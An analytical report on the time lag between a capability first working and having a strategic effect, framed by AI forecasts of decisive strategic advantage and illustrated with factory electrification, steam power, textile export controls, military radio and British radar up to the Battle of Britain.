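# The time lag between gaining a decisive capability and being able to use it

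## What is being measured: capability, use and effect

Inventions differ greatly in how soon they matter after they first work. The United States tested an atomic bomb on July 16, 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later (U.S. Department of Energy, *Timeline of Events*). Factories took much longer to benefit from electric power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machinery to about 1883, and *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) finds that American manufacturing got its major productivity gains from electrification only in the 1920s, about four decades later.

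Such delays matter wherever people expect a technical lead to settle a contest. A state or company can have something its rivals lack and still get little from it, because it has too few copies, too few trained people, the wrong organization or no permission to act. Meanwhile, its rivals keep working. These delays matter for AI because, according to several influential forecasts, whoever first builds very capable AI could dominate everyone else. We mostly have to infer how long it would take to get from building it to dominating, and the best evidence comes from older technology: steam and electric power, British radar, the Allied codebreaking known as Ultra, and the first nuclear weapons.

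### Terms

A capability is something an actor can do that it could not do before, such as detecting a bomber while it is still far out at sea. A strategic effect is a change in the outcome of a war, a crisis or an economic contest. A successful test has no strategic effect, and neither does a single use that does not change the outcome. The lag is the time from when a capability first works to when it has a strategic effect.

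A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability level. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns against confusing this length of time with how many more ideas the leader has, a mistake he had made in an earlier essay. A project's stock of private ideas can grow while its lead in years shrinks.

Even in clock time the same gap can give two answers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries developing AI and separates calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands today) from catch-up time (how long the leader could halt and still be ahead). The follower advances partly by its own research, at speed *a*, and partly by diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month. With *a* constant, catching a halted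 leader takes

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, and the last stretch depends on the follower's own slow research. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt, catch-up takes about twice as long as the calendar lag. Gan's main scenario has a follower six months behind who needs twelve months to draw level. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, but the distinction is real: a leader that stops to put its capability to use may have more time than its calendar lead suggests, and one that keeps advancing while its ideas leak may have less.

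The most demanding term in the AI debate is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages sufficient for a project or AI to achieve "complete world domination". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than destruction, because the holder might have to be safe from present and future attack. Most of the historical cases concern a smaller advantage, one that settled a single contest or looked as if it should have.

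### The stages between a demonstration and an effect

Writers on defense innovation usually divide the path into steps. The American Interest's *All That DARPA Can Be* (2015) describes an "extended pipeline" in which the Pentagon pays for research, development, prototyping, design, demonstration, testing and implementation, and then acts as the first customer. That sequence is detailed at the engineering end and thin after it. For measuring lags the later steps need more room:

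1. Working demonstration: the capability performs in a test or trial close enough to real conditions to show that it works. The lag starts here.
2. Production: factories, laboratories or data centers turn out enough of it to matter.
3. Fielding: enough copies reach the hands of trained users.
4. Organization and doctrine: the users rearrange their work around the capability. Doctrine is an armed force's settled view of how to fight with what it has.
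5. Permission to use: someone with authority, whether a head of government, a commander or a regulator, allows its use and perhaps attaches conditions.
6. Strategic effect: the outcome of the contest changes.

Money is enough to complete some of these stages but not others. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state adopting a military innovation needs both the funds to buy or build it and the organizational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. A rich state with a rigid army can therefore finish production but stall at the fourth stage. In medicine, AI systems that match human diagnosticians in research settings often need three to five more years for approval, integration and physician training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

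The stages can run at the same time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models when to release AI systems that have both civilian and harmful uses, explains that tasks done in sequence take the sum of their durations, while tasks done in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. Three stages of four, five and six months therefore take fifteen months in sequence and six in parallel. In the parallel case, the six-month stage determines the total, so halving either of the others saves no time.

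The stages of vaccine development can overlap. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to shorten a lag: spending more, working in parallel, starting a stage before the previous one has succeeded, and improving the procedures. In April 2020 the American company Inovio began its first human trial while its animal studies were still running. Planners also wanted factories ready before anyone knew which vaccine would work. Overlapping stages is risky, because a factory is wasted if its vaccine fails in trials. Organizations normally take that risk only in a crisis, so a lag measured in wartime may be a poor guide to the lag in peacetime.

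### The usable window

Whether a lead is worth anything depends on what remains of it once the leader can get an effect. Counting every duration from the date the leader's capability first works, the relation is:

usable window = time until a rival matches or counters the capability − the leader's lag

If the result is zero or less, the rival has its answer before the leader has its effect.

In an invented case, State A demonstrates a drone that gets through any existing air defense. Its enemy, State B, can build the same drone in 12 months and would then be able to hit back in kind. A needs seven months to build a useful number, four to train crews, and four more to rewrite its war plans and win cabinet approval. It does these things in order, so its lag is 15 months. B therefore has the drone three months before A's attacks can change anything, and A gains nothing from its 12-month lead.

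Suppose instead that A ordered the drones before the prototype flew, trained crews on simulators, and settled the plans and approval in advance. Four months after the demonstration, the drones are shifting the war in A's favor, which leaves a usable window of eight months from the same 12-month lead. That is enough if A needs six more months of attacks to force a settlement, but not if it needs ten. A positive window is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the lead to decide the war.

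B could also counter the drone instead of copying it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list adopting an innovation and countering it as a state's two internal responses. If B first sees the drone in month four, when the attacks begin to have an effect, and can adapt its air defenses within three months, its counter is ready in month seven. A's window then shrinks from eight months to three. If A had shown off the drone at its first flight, B would have been ready in month three and A would have had no window.

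Gan's model contains a similar relation. The leader has paused AI development under an agreement while the follower secretly continues, and the leader's time to respond is the follower's catch-up time minus its own delay in restarting. Although the capability gap stays the same, the follower's growing computing power cuts the catch-up time from 12 months when the pause begins to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A lead measured on the day of the demonstration can likewise overstate how much time the leader has if the rival's resources grow while the leader is still preparing.

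Durations are also uncertain, which softens the sharp line at zero. Commey asks when early access to an AI model gives selected defenders a real head start, and answers that they must finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before any scheduled public release. He assumes that deployment and substitution each have a constant chance of happening per unit of time. Leaving the scheduled release aside, the chance that the defenders finish first is then

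$$\frac{\text{average lead}}{\text{average lead}+\text{average lag}}$$

In the drone example, if the lead averages 12 months and the lag averages four, A has a 75% chance of being ready in time. If the lag averages 15 months, the chance is still 44%. The constant-chance assumption spreads durations very widely, so the real odds would probably be better for the quick state and worse for the slow one. But a forecast that compares only the two averages will sound more certain than it should.

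### Three reasons for non-use

The holder of a capability may get no strategic effect from it for any of three reasons, which outsiders often cannot tell apart. It may have been unable to use the capability because production, fielding or organization was incomplete. It may have held it back for fear that using it would show the enemy what to counter. Or it may have chosen not to use it on moral, political or prudential grounds.

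A state may fear revealing a military asset that depends on secrecy to be effective. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* calls such assets "clandestine capabilities". *Conceal or Reveal?*, by Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, describes the trade-off: a state can signal such a capability for political advantage or hide it to keep it effective in war. Green and Long find signaling more likely when the capability can potentially be duplicated and the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Secrecy extends the time in which the capability is usable by delaying the rival's counter, but it also restricts what the leading state can do during that time.

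The choice to use a capability is harder to classify, and writers on decisive strategic advantage disagree about it. Kokotajlo treats having the advantage and using it as separate matters, since the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that the definition should include plausible political will, because an option an actor would never take can hardly count as a decisive advantage. That definition is sensible for a rival judging how much to fear, but it loses information when used to measure lags, because a government that had the means and declined to use them would look the same as one that lacked them. Faster factories would help only the government that lacked the means. This report therefore treats ability and will separately, though they are sometimes hard to separate in historical cases. For example,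 a government with a handful of weapons may decline to use them partly because a handful would not be enough.

### Choosing the dates

The length of a measured lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Medicine has the best-documented example, a widely repeated figure of 17 years from research to clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three that had reached 17 years by measuring different things. Balas and Bohen measured from original research to implementation, Grant and colleagues traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, and Wratschko measured from drug discovery to commercialization. Balas and Bohen got their total by adding results from separate studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. Morris and colleagues found that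 allowing for this range put the total anywhere from 17 to 23 years.

The start of a lag is usually harder to date than the end. Hanney and colleagues call it "always problematic", and note that the research behind Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine began well before January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. For the atomic bomb, the lag to Hiroshima is three weeks if measured from the July test, but more than six and a half years if measured from the discovery of fission, which the National Park Service dates to December 1938. The July test was also of the plutonium design dropped on Nagasaki, not the uranium design dropped on Hiroshima, so the three weeks don't measure the lag for a single design. For factory electrification, the end is harder to date. By David and Wright's figures, electricity supplied just over half of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in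 1929, so the lag from 1883 is 36 or 46 years, depending on which level counts as arrival.

For each historical case, this report measures two lags from the working demonstration, one to the first operational use and one to the first strategic effect. It notes any earlier discovery separately. The date of first use is usually on record, but the date of first effect depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the capability, and historians often dispute it. The effect can come years after the first use if early use achieves little. It can also come before the first use, since a rival may back down because it knows about a weapon that nobody has fired yet. Where the sources disagree or give only a season or a year, the report gives the lag as a range.

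## Steam, electricity and the slow gains from industrial inventions

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and the first factory motors followed about a year later, so nearly all of the four-decade lag in factory electrification came after the first operational use. Firms could buy working motors, but owners took a long time to learn how motors could be useful and even longer to rebuild their factories around them.

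### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

Small steam engines wasted fuel, so most steam-powered factories had a single large one. According to Devine, the engine turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling along the whole length of each floor. Leather belts linked these to shorter shafts, and more belts linked the shorter shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts ran to the next floor through holes in the ceiling. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

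Owners of the early electric factories replaced the steam engine with a large motor and connected it to the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, and both stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing had changed on the factory floor. For a large plant with a good steam engine, the switch often saved no money. The engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that steam was still the cheaper way to produce power in large amounts.

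In the 1890s some firms began to cut the shafting into short lengths, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. With this "group drive", one department could stop, or work overtime, without turning the shafts in the others. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so even the largest of these savings lowered total costs by less than 1%. An owner who thought of electricity as a cheaper way to turn shafts had little reason to switch quickly.

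The large gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. This usually cost more to install. A motor that drove a group of machines had to supply only their average demand, while a separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak, so the combined capacity of separate motors was often five to seven times greater. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel through the space that the belts had filled, operators could control speeds more closely, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. David and Wright add that walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so firms could put up light, single-storey buildings and move materials through them in a line.

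In 1901 the Columbia University professor F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output had risen by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Manufacturers who reported results to engineering societies were probably the most successful, so the average gain may have been smaller. Still, engineers knew the source of the benefit about two decades before it appeared in national statistics.

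Devine's figures allow a comparison between the spread of motors and the productivity of American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power rose from almost nothing to more than half, yet output per hour rose by only 28% and output per unit of capital fell. Over the next ten years output per hour rose by 72%. David and Wright use total factor productivity, which compares output with labor and capital combined. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so the cause must have been something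 most of manufacturing had in common.

Rising wages were another possible cause of the productivity surge, besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws of the early 1920s kept it low. Relative to prices, hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. This gave employers a new reason to economize on labor, just as cheap power and a favorable investment climate made new factories attractive. David and Wright attribute the surge to this coincidence. The four-decade lag therefore partly reflects when the labor market changed, and motors alone might have raised productivity more gradually.

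### Why owners waited

The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He traces the delay to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam and water power (quoted in Pethokoukis, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, 2023). To get the full benefit of electricity, an owner would have had to scrap a sound building, a working engine and a mile of shafting. Few did, and a shoe factory in Maine was still using electricity to turn its line shafts in 1962.

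Owners who did want to rebuild lacked suitable machines, cheap power and expertise, which they could not easily supply themselves. Toolmakers still designed machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products to take individual motors, and as late as 1928 a textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. Cheap power from central utilities was also slow to arrive. In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories still ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57%. David also stresses that factory architects and electrical engineers had to gain experience by working out the details for many kinds of plant in many places.

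There is an arithmetical reason, too, for gains to come late. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), David notes that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. A simple model gives this result. Suppose a new method lowers unit costs by a fraction *s*, and a share *x* of output uses it. Average cost is then 1 − *sx* of its old level, and productivity grows at the rate

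$$\frac{s\,\dot{x}}{1-sx}$$

where $\dot{x}$ is the speed at which the share rises. If the method spreads along the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, this rate peaks at

$$x=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-s}}{s}$$

which is always more than one half. For a method that lowers costs by a quarter, the peak comes when 54% of output uses it, close to the electric share of factory power in 1919.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because the same model implies that productivity growth would already have been about 70% of its peak at a 25% electric share, the level of 1909. Actual growth around 1909 was less than a fifth of its 1920s rate. The electric share must therefore omit much of what determined productivity growth, most obviously how factories used their motors. A motor that turned an old line shaft and a motor inside a new lathe both added to the share, but only the new lathe allowed the owner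 to rearrange the work.

### Steam, and the average for 166 countries

Steam took even longer to raise productivity. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimated its contribution to British growth using growth accounting, which divides output growth into the parts due to more labor, more capital and greater efficiency. Steam contributed little before 1830, and its impact peaked around 1870, about a hundred years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769.

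Steam and electricity were delayed for different reasons. Crafts finds that steam realized its potential only when high-pressure engines arrived after 1850, so for much of that century the technology itself was not good enough. Reorganization mattered less for steam because, according to Devine, a steam engine could turn the same shafts as a water wheel, and switching from water power required far less redesign than electricity did. The lag measured from Watt's engine therefore includes decades of further invention, which gives forecasters a reason to ask whether a technology's first working version still needs major improvement before it will matter.

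Later technologies seem to have raised growth sooner. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compared steam in Britain, electricity in the United States and American computing and communications. It concluded that computing was already making a relatively large contribution to growth before 1995, within about 25 years of the first microprocessor.

The broadest estimates come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn fitted a model in which use of a technology climbs steeply soon after adoption and then levels off, and they inferred each country's adoption date from the curvature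 of its usage over time, not from records of first use.

This average is closer to a measure of how long the typical country trailed the inventor than of how long the inventor took to benefit. It runs from invention to the start of adoption, so it omits the time between first use and large gains, which made up most of the delay in American factories. It also includes many poor countries that no leading power regarded as a rival, and a leader's strongest competitor would normally trail by much less.

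### Britain's attempt to keep its machines at home

A leader that needs decades to benefit from an invention has good reason to slow its rivals. Britain tried to do this by restricting exports of the machines that had transformed its textile industry. Parliament had already restricted the emigration of skilled craftsmen in 1718. In 1774 it banned the export of tools used to make cotton and linen, and in the 1780s it extended the controls to more machinery and to models and plans. It let craftsmen leave freely from 1824 and licensed the export of some machines from 1825, but it kept a ban on exporting textile machinery until 1843.

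People took the knowledge abroad anyway, mostly in memory. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769. Samuel Slater, who had been an apprentice in an English mill that used Arkwright's machines, sailed for the United States in 1789 without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he had similar machines spinning cotton at Pawtucket, Rhode Island. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British mills during a stay that ended in 1812. Working largely from memory and with the mechanic Paul Moody, he had a power loom running at Waltham, Massachusetts, by about 1814. The English mechanic William Cockerill was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

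Roughly 21 years passed between Arkwright's patent and a successful American copy, but Slater needed only about a year after he arrived. Customs officers could seize a crate more easily than they could identify a mechanic on a passenger ship. The bans may still have delayed some copying, but nobody can observe how fast the machines would have spread without them. Britain remained the dominant cotton manufacturer long after Slater's mill opened, because a few working copies did not give the United States Britain's experienced workforce, machine builders or markets.

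### Electricity in the armed forces

Armies and navies have stronger reasons than textile mills to adopt an invention quickly, but Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that electricity changed them slowly. They call this a "general-purpose military transformation", in which a general-purpose technology finds many separate military uses, raises the output of war industries, and takes a long time to have its most important effects. They expect the benefits to go mainly to forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Their account gives the wider economy more weight than theories such as Horowitz's, which emphasize a force's own money and organization.

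Radio is their best evidence on timing. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900, navies first used them in war in 1904 and 1905, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Aircraft radios worked very badly in the First World War, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with radios until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration.

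Some of the delay came from inside the armed services. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. Captains out of sight of land had made their own decisions, and radio let headquarters give them orders. Completing the change took the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Wilson. Experts and popular writers also misjudged what electricity would do. Popular writers predicted electric death rays, while the American naval officer Bradley Fiske, who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

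Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, a narrower invention of the same period, to show that general-purpose technologies are special. The US Navy introduced the *Holland*, generally considered the first modern submarine, in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. Ding and Dafoe call this 13-year delay relatively short, but radio took only a year longer in the British fleet, from the first equipment in 1900 to a working, if patchy, network in 1914.

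Much of the contrast depends on counting radio's lag from a physics experiment and the submarine's from a finished vessel, although electrically propelled submarines had appeared in the mid-1880s. It also depends on including slower services, such as air forces. One late case, the electric-powered minigun that American forces used in Vietnam, looks more like a new weapon than a delayed effect of the electric motor. The evidence supports the claim that electricity took many decades to spread through entire armed forces, but gives much weaker support to the claim that each application was slow.

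A single application of a technology can have a strategic effect long before the wider transformation is complete. Ding and Dafoe's examples include the telegraph, which helped Prussia mobilize quickly and win in 1870, and British radio intelligence, which one assessment ranks as the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines in the First World War. Britain also broke German diplomatic codes and so obtained the Zimmermann telegram, a German proposal for an alliance with Mexico that helped bring the United States into the war.

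Electricity had a larger military effect through industry, but it came later. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined, and Ding and Dafoe credit electrified mass production with much of this capacity. This was about six decades after the first electric motors were used in factories. Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, but they are describing this slower process. A state does not need to wait for its whole economy to change if a single use of the technology is enough to win.

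### Would one determined state or firm have to wait as long?

Most of these lags are averages over thousands of owners who decided separately and faced no emergency, so they can be long even if each owner moves quickly once it decides to act. A company building a new plant had no old shafting to write off. For example, a company that electrified its new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, had to wait only for the mill to be built. In 1893 it accepted General Electric's bid, the most expensive it received, because General Electric offered 17 separate motors for groups of machines, while competitors proposed large motors to turn the line shafts.

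Central direction could also speed up adoption across a whole country. Britain had fallen behind the United States in large-scale electricity supply, with many small local companies and few regional networks. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, David and Wright report, electric power had spread about as far through British manufacturing as through American. War similarly sped up production. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

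David and Wright attribute Britain's rapid catch-up partly to its position as a follower, which let it adopt a mature system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. If a leader spends decades learning how to use an invention, a rival that watches may need only a few years, leaving the leader less time to use its advantage. Although Britain caught up in adoption, total factor productivity in its manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that management and schooling were part of the reason, since American high schools were producing workers who could easily learn new routines.

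Determination would have helped least where machines and expertise were lacking. A manufacturer with unlimited funds in 1890 could have scrapped a steam plant at once, but no toolmaker sold a full range of machines designed for individual motors, and few engineers had ever laid out a factory around them. On a rough reading of Devine's dates, these shortages explain much of the delay up to about 1905, and reluctance to scrap old plants explains more of it afterwards. A single committed owner could have overcome that reluctance entirely. Paying toolmakers and training engineers might have shortened the earlier delay too, but the history of American factories cannot show by how much. David warns against using the pace of electrification to predict that of a later technology, because the path depends on private and public decisions that people have yet to make.

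Among these cases, Imperial Russia is the best test of whether determination was enough, and its results were poor. According to Ding and Dafoe, its military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists, pushed for a domestic industry and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. It succeeded in a few specialties. Russian electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and Russian operators jammed Japanese radio in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Russia also lagged Britain less in submarines than in electrical equipment, so general backwardness or a conservative officer corps cannot fully explain its poor results with electricity.

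Russia lacked leading electrical companies of its own and enough skilled people. When the First World War cut off imports, its industry could not make the high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments it had bought abroad. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners. Poor communications were not the only reason for the defeat, but the army could not have fixed them quickly, because it depended on an industry that took decades to build. Ding and Dafoe calculate from Comin and Hobijn's data that Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930.

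## Radar, 1935 to 1943: from detecting aircraft to defending against them

Imperial Russia pushed for military electricity without its own electrical industry. Britain in the 1930s had the industry and an urgent problem to solve, so radar is a better test of how fast a determined state can move. British engineers first showed in February 1935 that radio could detect an aircraft. An air defense system based on radar was working when war broke out in September 1939, and it faced its main test in the summer of 1940. The lag was about four and a half years to first operational use and about five and a half to the first strategic effect, if radar changed the outcome of the Battle of Britain.

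Britain had no lead in radar equipment itself. Germany, the United States and Japan were all studying radar by the early 1930s, and Germany had better sets than Britain in 1939.

### How radar locates an aircraft

A pulsed radar sends out a short burst of radio waves and then waits for an echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, *c*, and have to go out and come back, so an echo that arrives after a time *t* comes from an object at range

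$$R=\frac{ct}{2}$$

An aircraft 80 miles away returns an echo in a little under a thousandth of a second. The transmitter pauses between pulses because transmitting continuously tends to drown out the faint echo.

Britain's first radar network, Chain Home, sent radio waves over a wide area from fixed towers up to 350 feet tall. Its operators worked out a target's direction by comparing the strength of the echo in receiving aerials set at right angles, and estimated its height by comparing aerials at different levels. Most later radars found direction by sweeping a narrow beam around like a searchlight, since the echo was strongest when the beam pointed at the target.

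The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the aerial, so a narrow beam requires an aerial much larger than the wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, a dish one meter across gives a beam of about six degrees. At 1.5 meters, a typical wavelength for early airborne sets, the same beam would require an aerial 15 meters across. Chain Home's waves were more than 10 meters long. Engineers knew shorter waves would be better, but in 1935 they had no way to generate them with enough power.

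### From Daventry to a working system

In the Royal Air Force's 1934 exercise, fighters intercepted only two of every five attacking aircraft. *The Strategy of the Boffins* (Cortes, 2026) describes a government report from that November, which estimated that fighters needed 16 minutes of warning to intercept bombers flying at 250 miles per hour. Defenders therefore had to detect the bombers about 70 miles from the coast, much farther than any human observer could see or hear.

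The Air Ministry turned to a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard, which first met in January 1935. The radio engineer Robert Watson-Watt had looked into a "death ray" and found it would need too much power. His assistant Arnold Wilkins remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed aircraft disturbing their radio signals, and proposed using the effect to detect bombers. Hugh Dowding, who oversaw research for the RAF, was impressed, but a £10,000 grant depended on a successful test, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. On February 26 a Heyford bomber flew near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry, and a receiver on the ground picked up the reflected waves.

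The BBC's signal was continuous, so the test showed that an aircraft was present but not how far away it was. By July Watson-Watt's team was detecting aircraft at 40 miles with its own equipment. Counting from July would shorten the lag by five months.

According to Penley's *Early Radar History*, the Treasury provided £60,000 in December 1935 for five stations to cover the Thames Estuary, and the one at Bawdsey was operating by August 1936. Watson-Watt followed what he called "the cult of the imperfect", building an adequate set from available parts instead of waiting for a better one.

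Tizard meanwhile worked on how fighters would use the warning. In August 1936 the RAF began interception trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield in Kent. At first the bombers flew a straight, agreed course, and fighters met them on 26 of 28 runs. Interceptions sometimes failed once the bombers could turn at will, because the controllers had to keep calculating new courses. Tizard offered them a shortcut, later nicknamed the "Tizzy angle". If both aircraft fly at the same speed, the fighter should fly at the same angle to the line between them as the bomber does, and they will meet at the tip of an isosceles triangle. By April 1937 controllers could bring fighters within three miles of a maneuvering bomber in 17 of 20 trials.

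Accounts differ on whether these early trials used radar. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) describes them as including a radar station. Campbell, in *Doing 'All We Can To Help Mr Tizard'*, cites a meeting on April 21, 1937, where participants noted that no radar had yet been available for them. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the officer who arranged the trials, and wants to give him more of the credit, but that gives her no obvious reason to get this detail wrong. If she is right, the RAF was learning to use radar plots before it had any, and so began the organizational stage well before production was complete.

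The trials were supposed to last a few months but continued for two years, because each solution exposed another problem. Several stations would report the same aircraft in slightly different places, and the map soon filled with false tracks. For an exercise in August 1937, the researchers at Bawdsey set up a "filter room" to combine the reports into one track per raid. A contemporary report quoted in DeGering's *Radar Contact* specified that each local control room needed one plot per minute for every raid. The filter room moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Bentley Priory, near London, and took control there on November 8, 1938.

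Fighter Command practiced on unsuspecting Dutch and German airliners. During the summer exercises of 1939, the first complete test, scientists watched the staff at work and noticed that the staff often lost a track when a raid passed from one section to the next, a problem that better radar sets would not have solved. The scientists recommended giving one officer the sole job of maintaining the track.

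By then Britain had spent £10 million on radar contracts. Sources disagree on how many Chain Home stations were finished. The Office of the Secretary of Defense counts 18 in September 1939 and Cortes counts 20, while DeGering says 29 were already on watch in April. By the summer of 1940 there were 30, along with 31 smaller "Chain Home Low" stations to detect aircraft flying beneath the main beams.

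Four and a half years was fast partly because much of the organization was older than radar. In 1918 Major-General E. B. Ashmore's defenses around London already had gridded maps, standard counters and fixed reporting sequences. Ashmore later founded the Observer Corps, whose volunteers tracked aircraft by eye and ear. The RAF had to add radar to a familiar kind of system, which was much easier than inventing both.

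### One plot, from station to fighter

Dowding took charge of Fighter Command in 1936, and the arrangement became known as the Dowding system. In *The Battle Re-Thought* (Probert and Cox, 1991), the historian Derek Wood follows a typical raid through the system. A coastal station detects the German aircraft as they gather over France and telephones their position and height to the Filter Room. A plotter gives the raid a number. Once the track looks clean, the Filter Room staff pass it simultaneously to Fighter Command's operations room and to the regional headquarters, called Groups, and their local Sectors.

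Dowding's official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), explains who made each decision. Fighter Command identified the raid and, if there was doubt, assigned it to a Group. The Group commander chose a Sector and the number of fighters. The Sector controller sent up the squadrons and directed them by radio until their leader saw the enemy and took over. To follow his own aircraft, the controller relied on selected fighters that transmitted a signal for 15 seconds of every minute. Chain Home faced out to sea, so the Observer Corps tracked the raid after it crossed the coast.

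The RAF's *Battle of Britain* gives the overall time limits, and the other sources supply some of the steps:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Detection to the bombers' arrival at a target | about 20 minutes |
| Radar station to Filter Room, then to Group and Sector | 4 minutes at best |
| Order to takeoff, for a squadron at "standby" | 2 minutes |
| Order to takeoff, for a squadron at "readiness" | 5 minutes |
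| Order to takeoff, for a squadron merely "available" | 20 minutes |
| Scramble to interception | 16 minutes |

Subtracting 16 minutes from 20 left four to decide on a response, and relaying the plot could take all four. A raid flying at 240 miles per hour covered 16 miles in that time, so the Sector controller had to send fighters to where the bombers would be. He could gain time by putting squadrons on standby while the raid was still forming over France. Plotters used counters in three colors, one for each five-minute period, so that everyone could see which positions were old.

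A squadron that was only "available" would have taken off as the bombs fell. With radar, most fighters could stay on the ground until they were needed, but only if someone had already chosen the right ones to keep ready.

### Did radar decide the Battle of Britain?

Germany needed control of the air before it could land an army in England. Its air force, the Luftwaffe, began its main offensive on August 13, 1940, concentrated on London from September 7, and met unexpectedly strong resistance there on September 15. Hitler then postponed the invasion indefinitely.

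Dowding called radar's warnings "a vital factor" and said no other means could have provided them. Without radar, the RAF would have had to keep fighters constantly in the air over every likely target, and it had far too few. By its own figures, it had 749 fighters available at the height of the battle, against 2,550 German aircraft of all kinds. The German fighter commander Adolf Galland, whom DeGering quotes, called radar and fighter control an "extraordinary advantage". Both men had reasons to stress radar's importance, since Dowding had built the system and Galland, having lost, may have preferred to blame the enemy's equipment.

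Much in Dowding's own despatch also supports a skeptical view. Chain Home could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet, and its estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400%. The Observer Corps was the only means of tracking raids inland. Dowding regarded the Cabinet's refusal to send more fighters to France as one of the war's turning points, and he thought the "magical" rise in aircraft production under Lord Beaverbrook was perhaps as important. By his account, the position was critical even with radar, and most squadrons had been reduced to training units.

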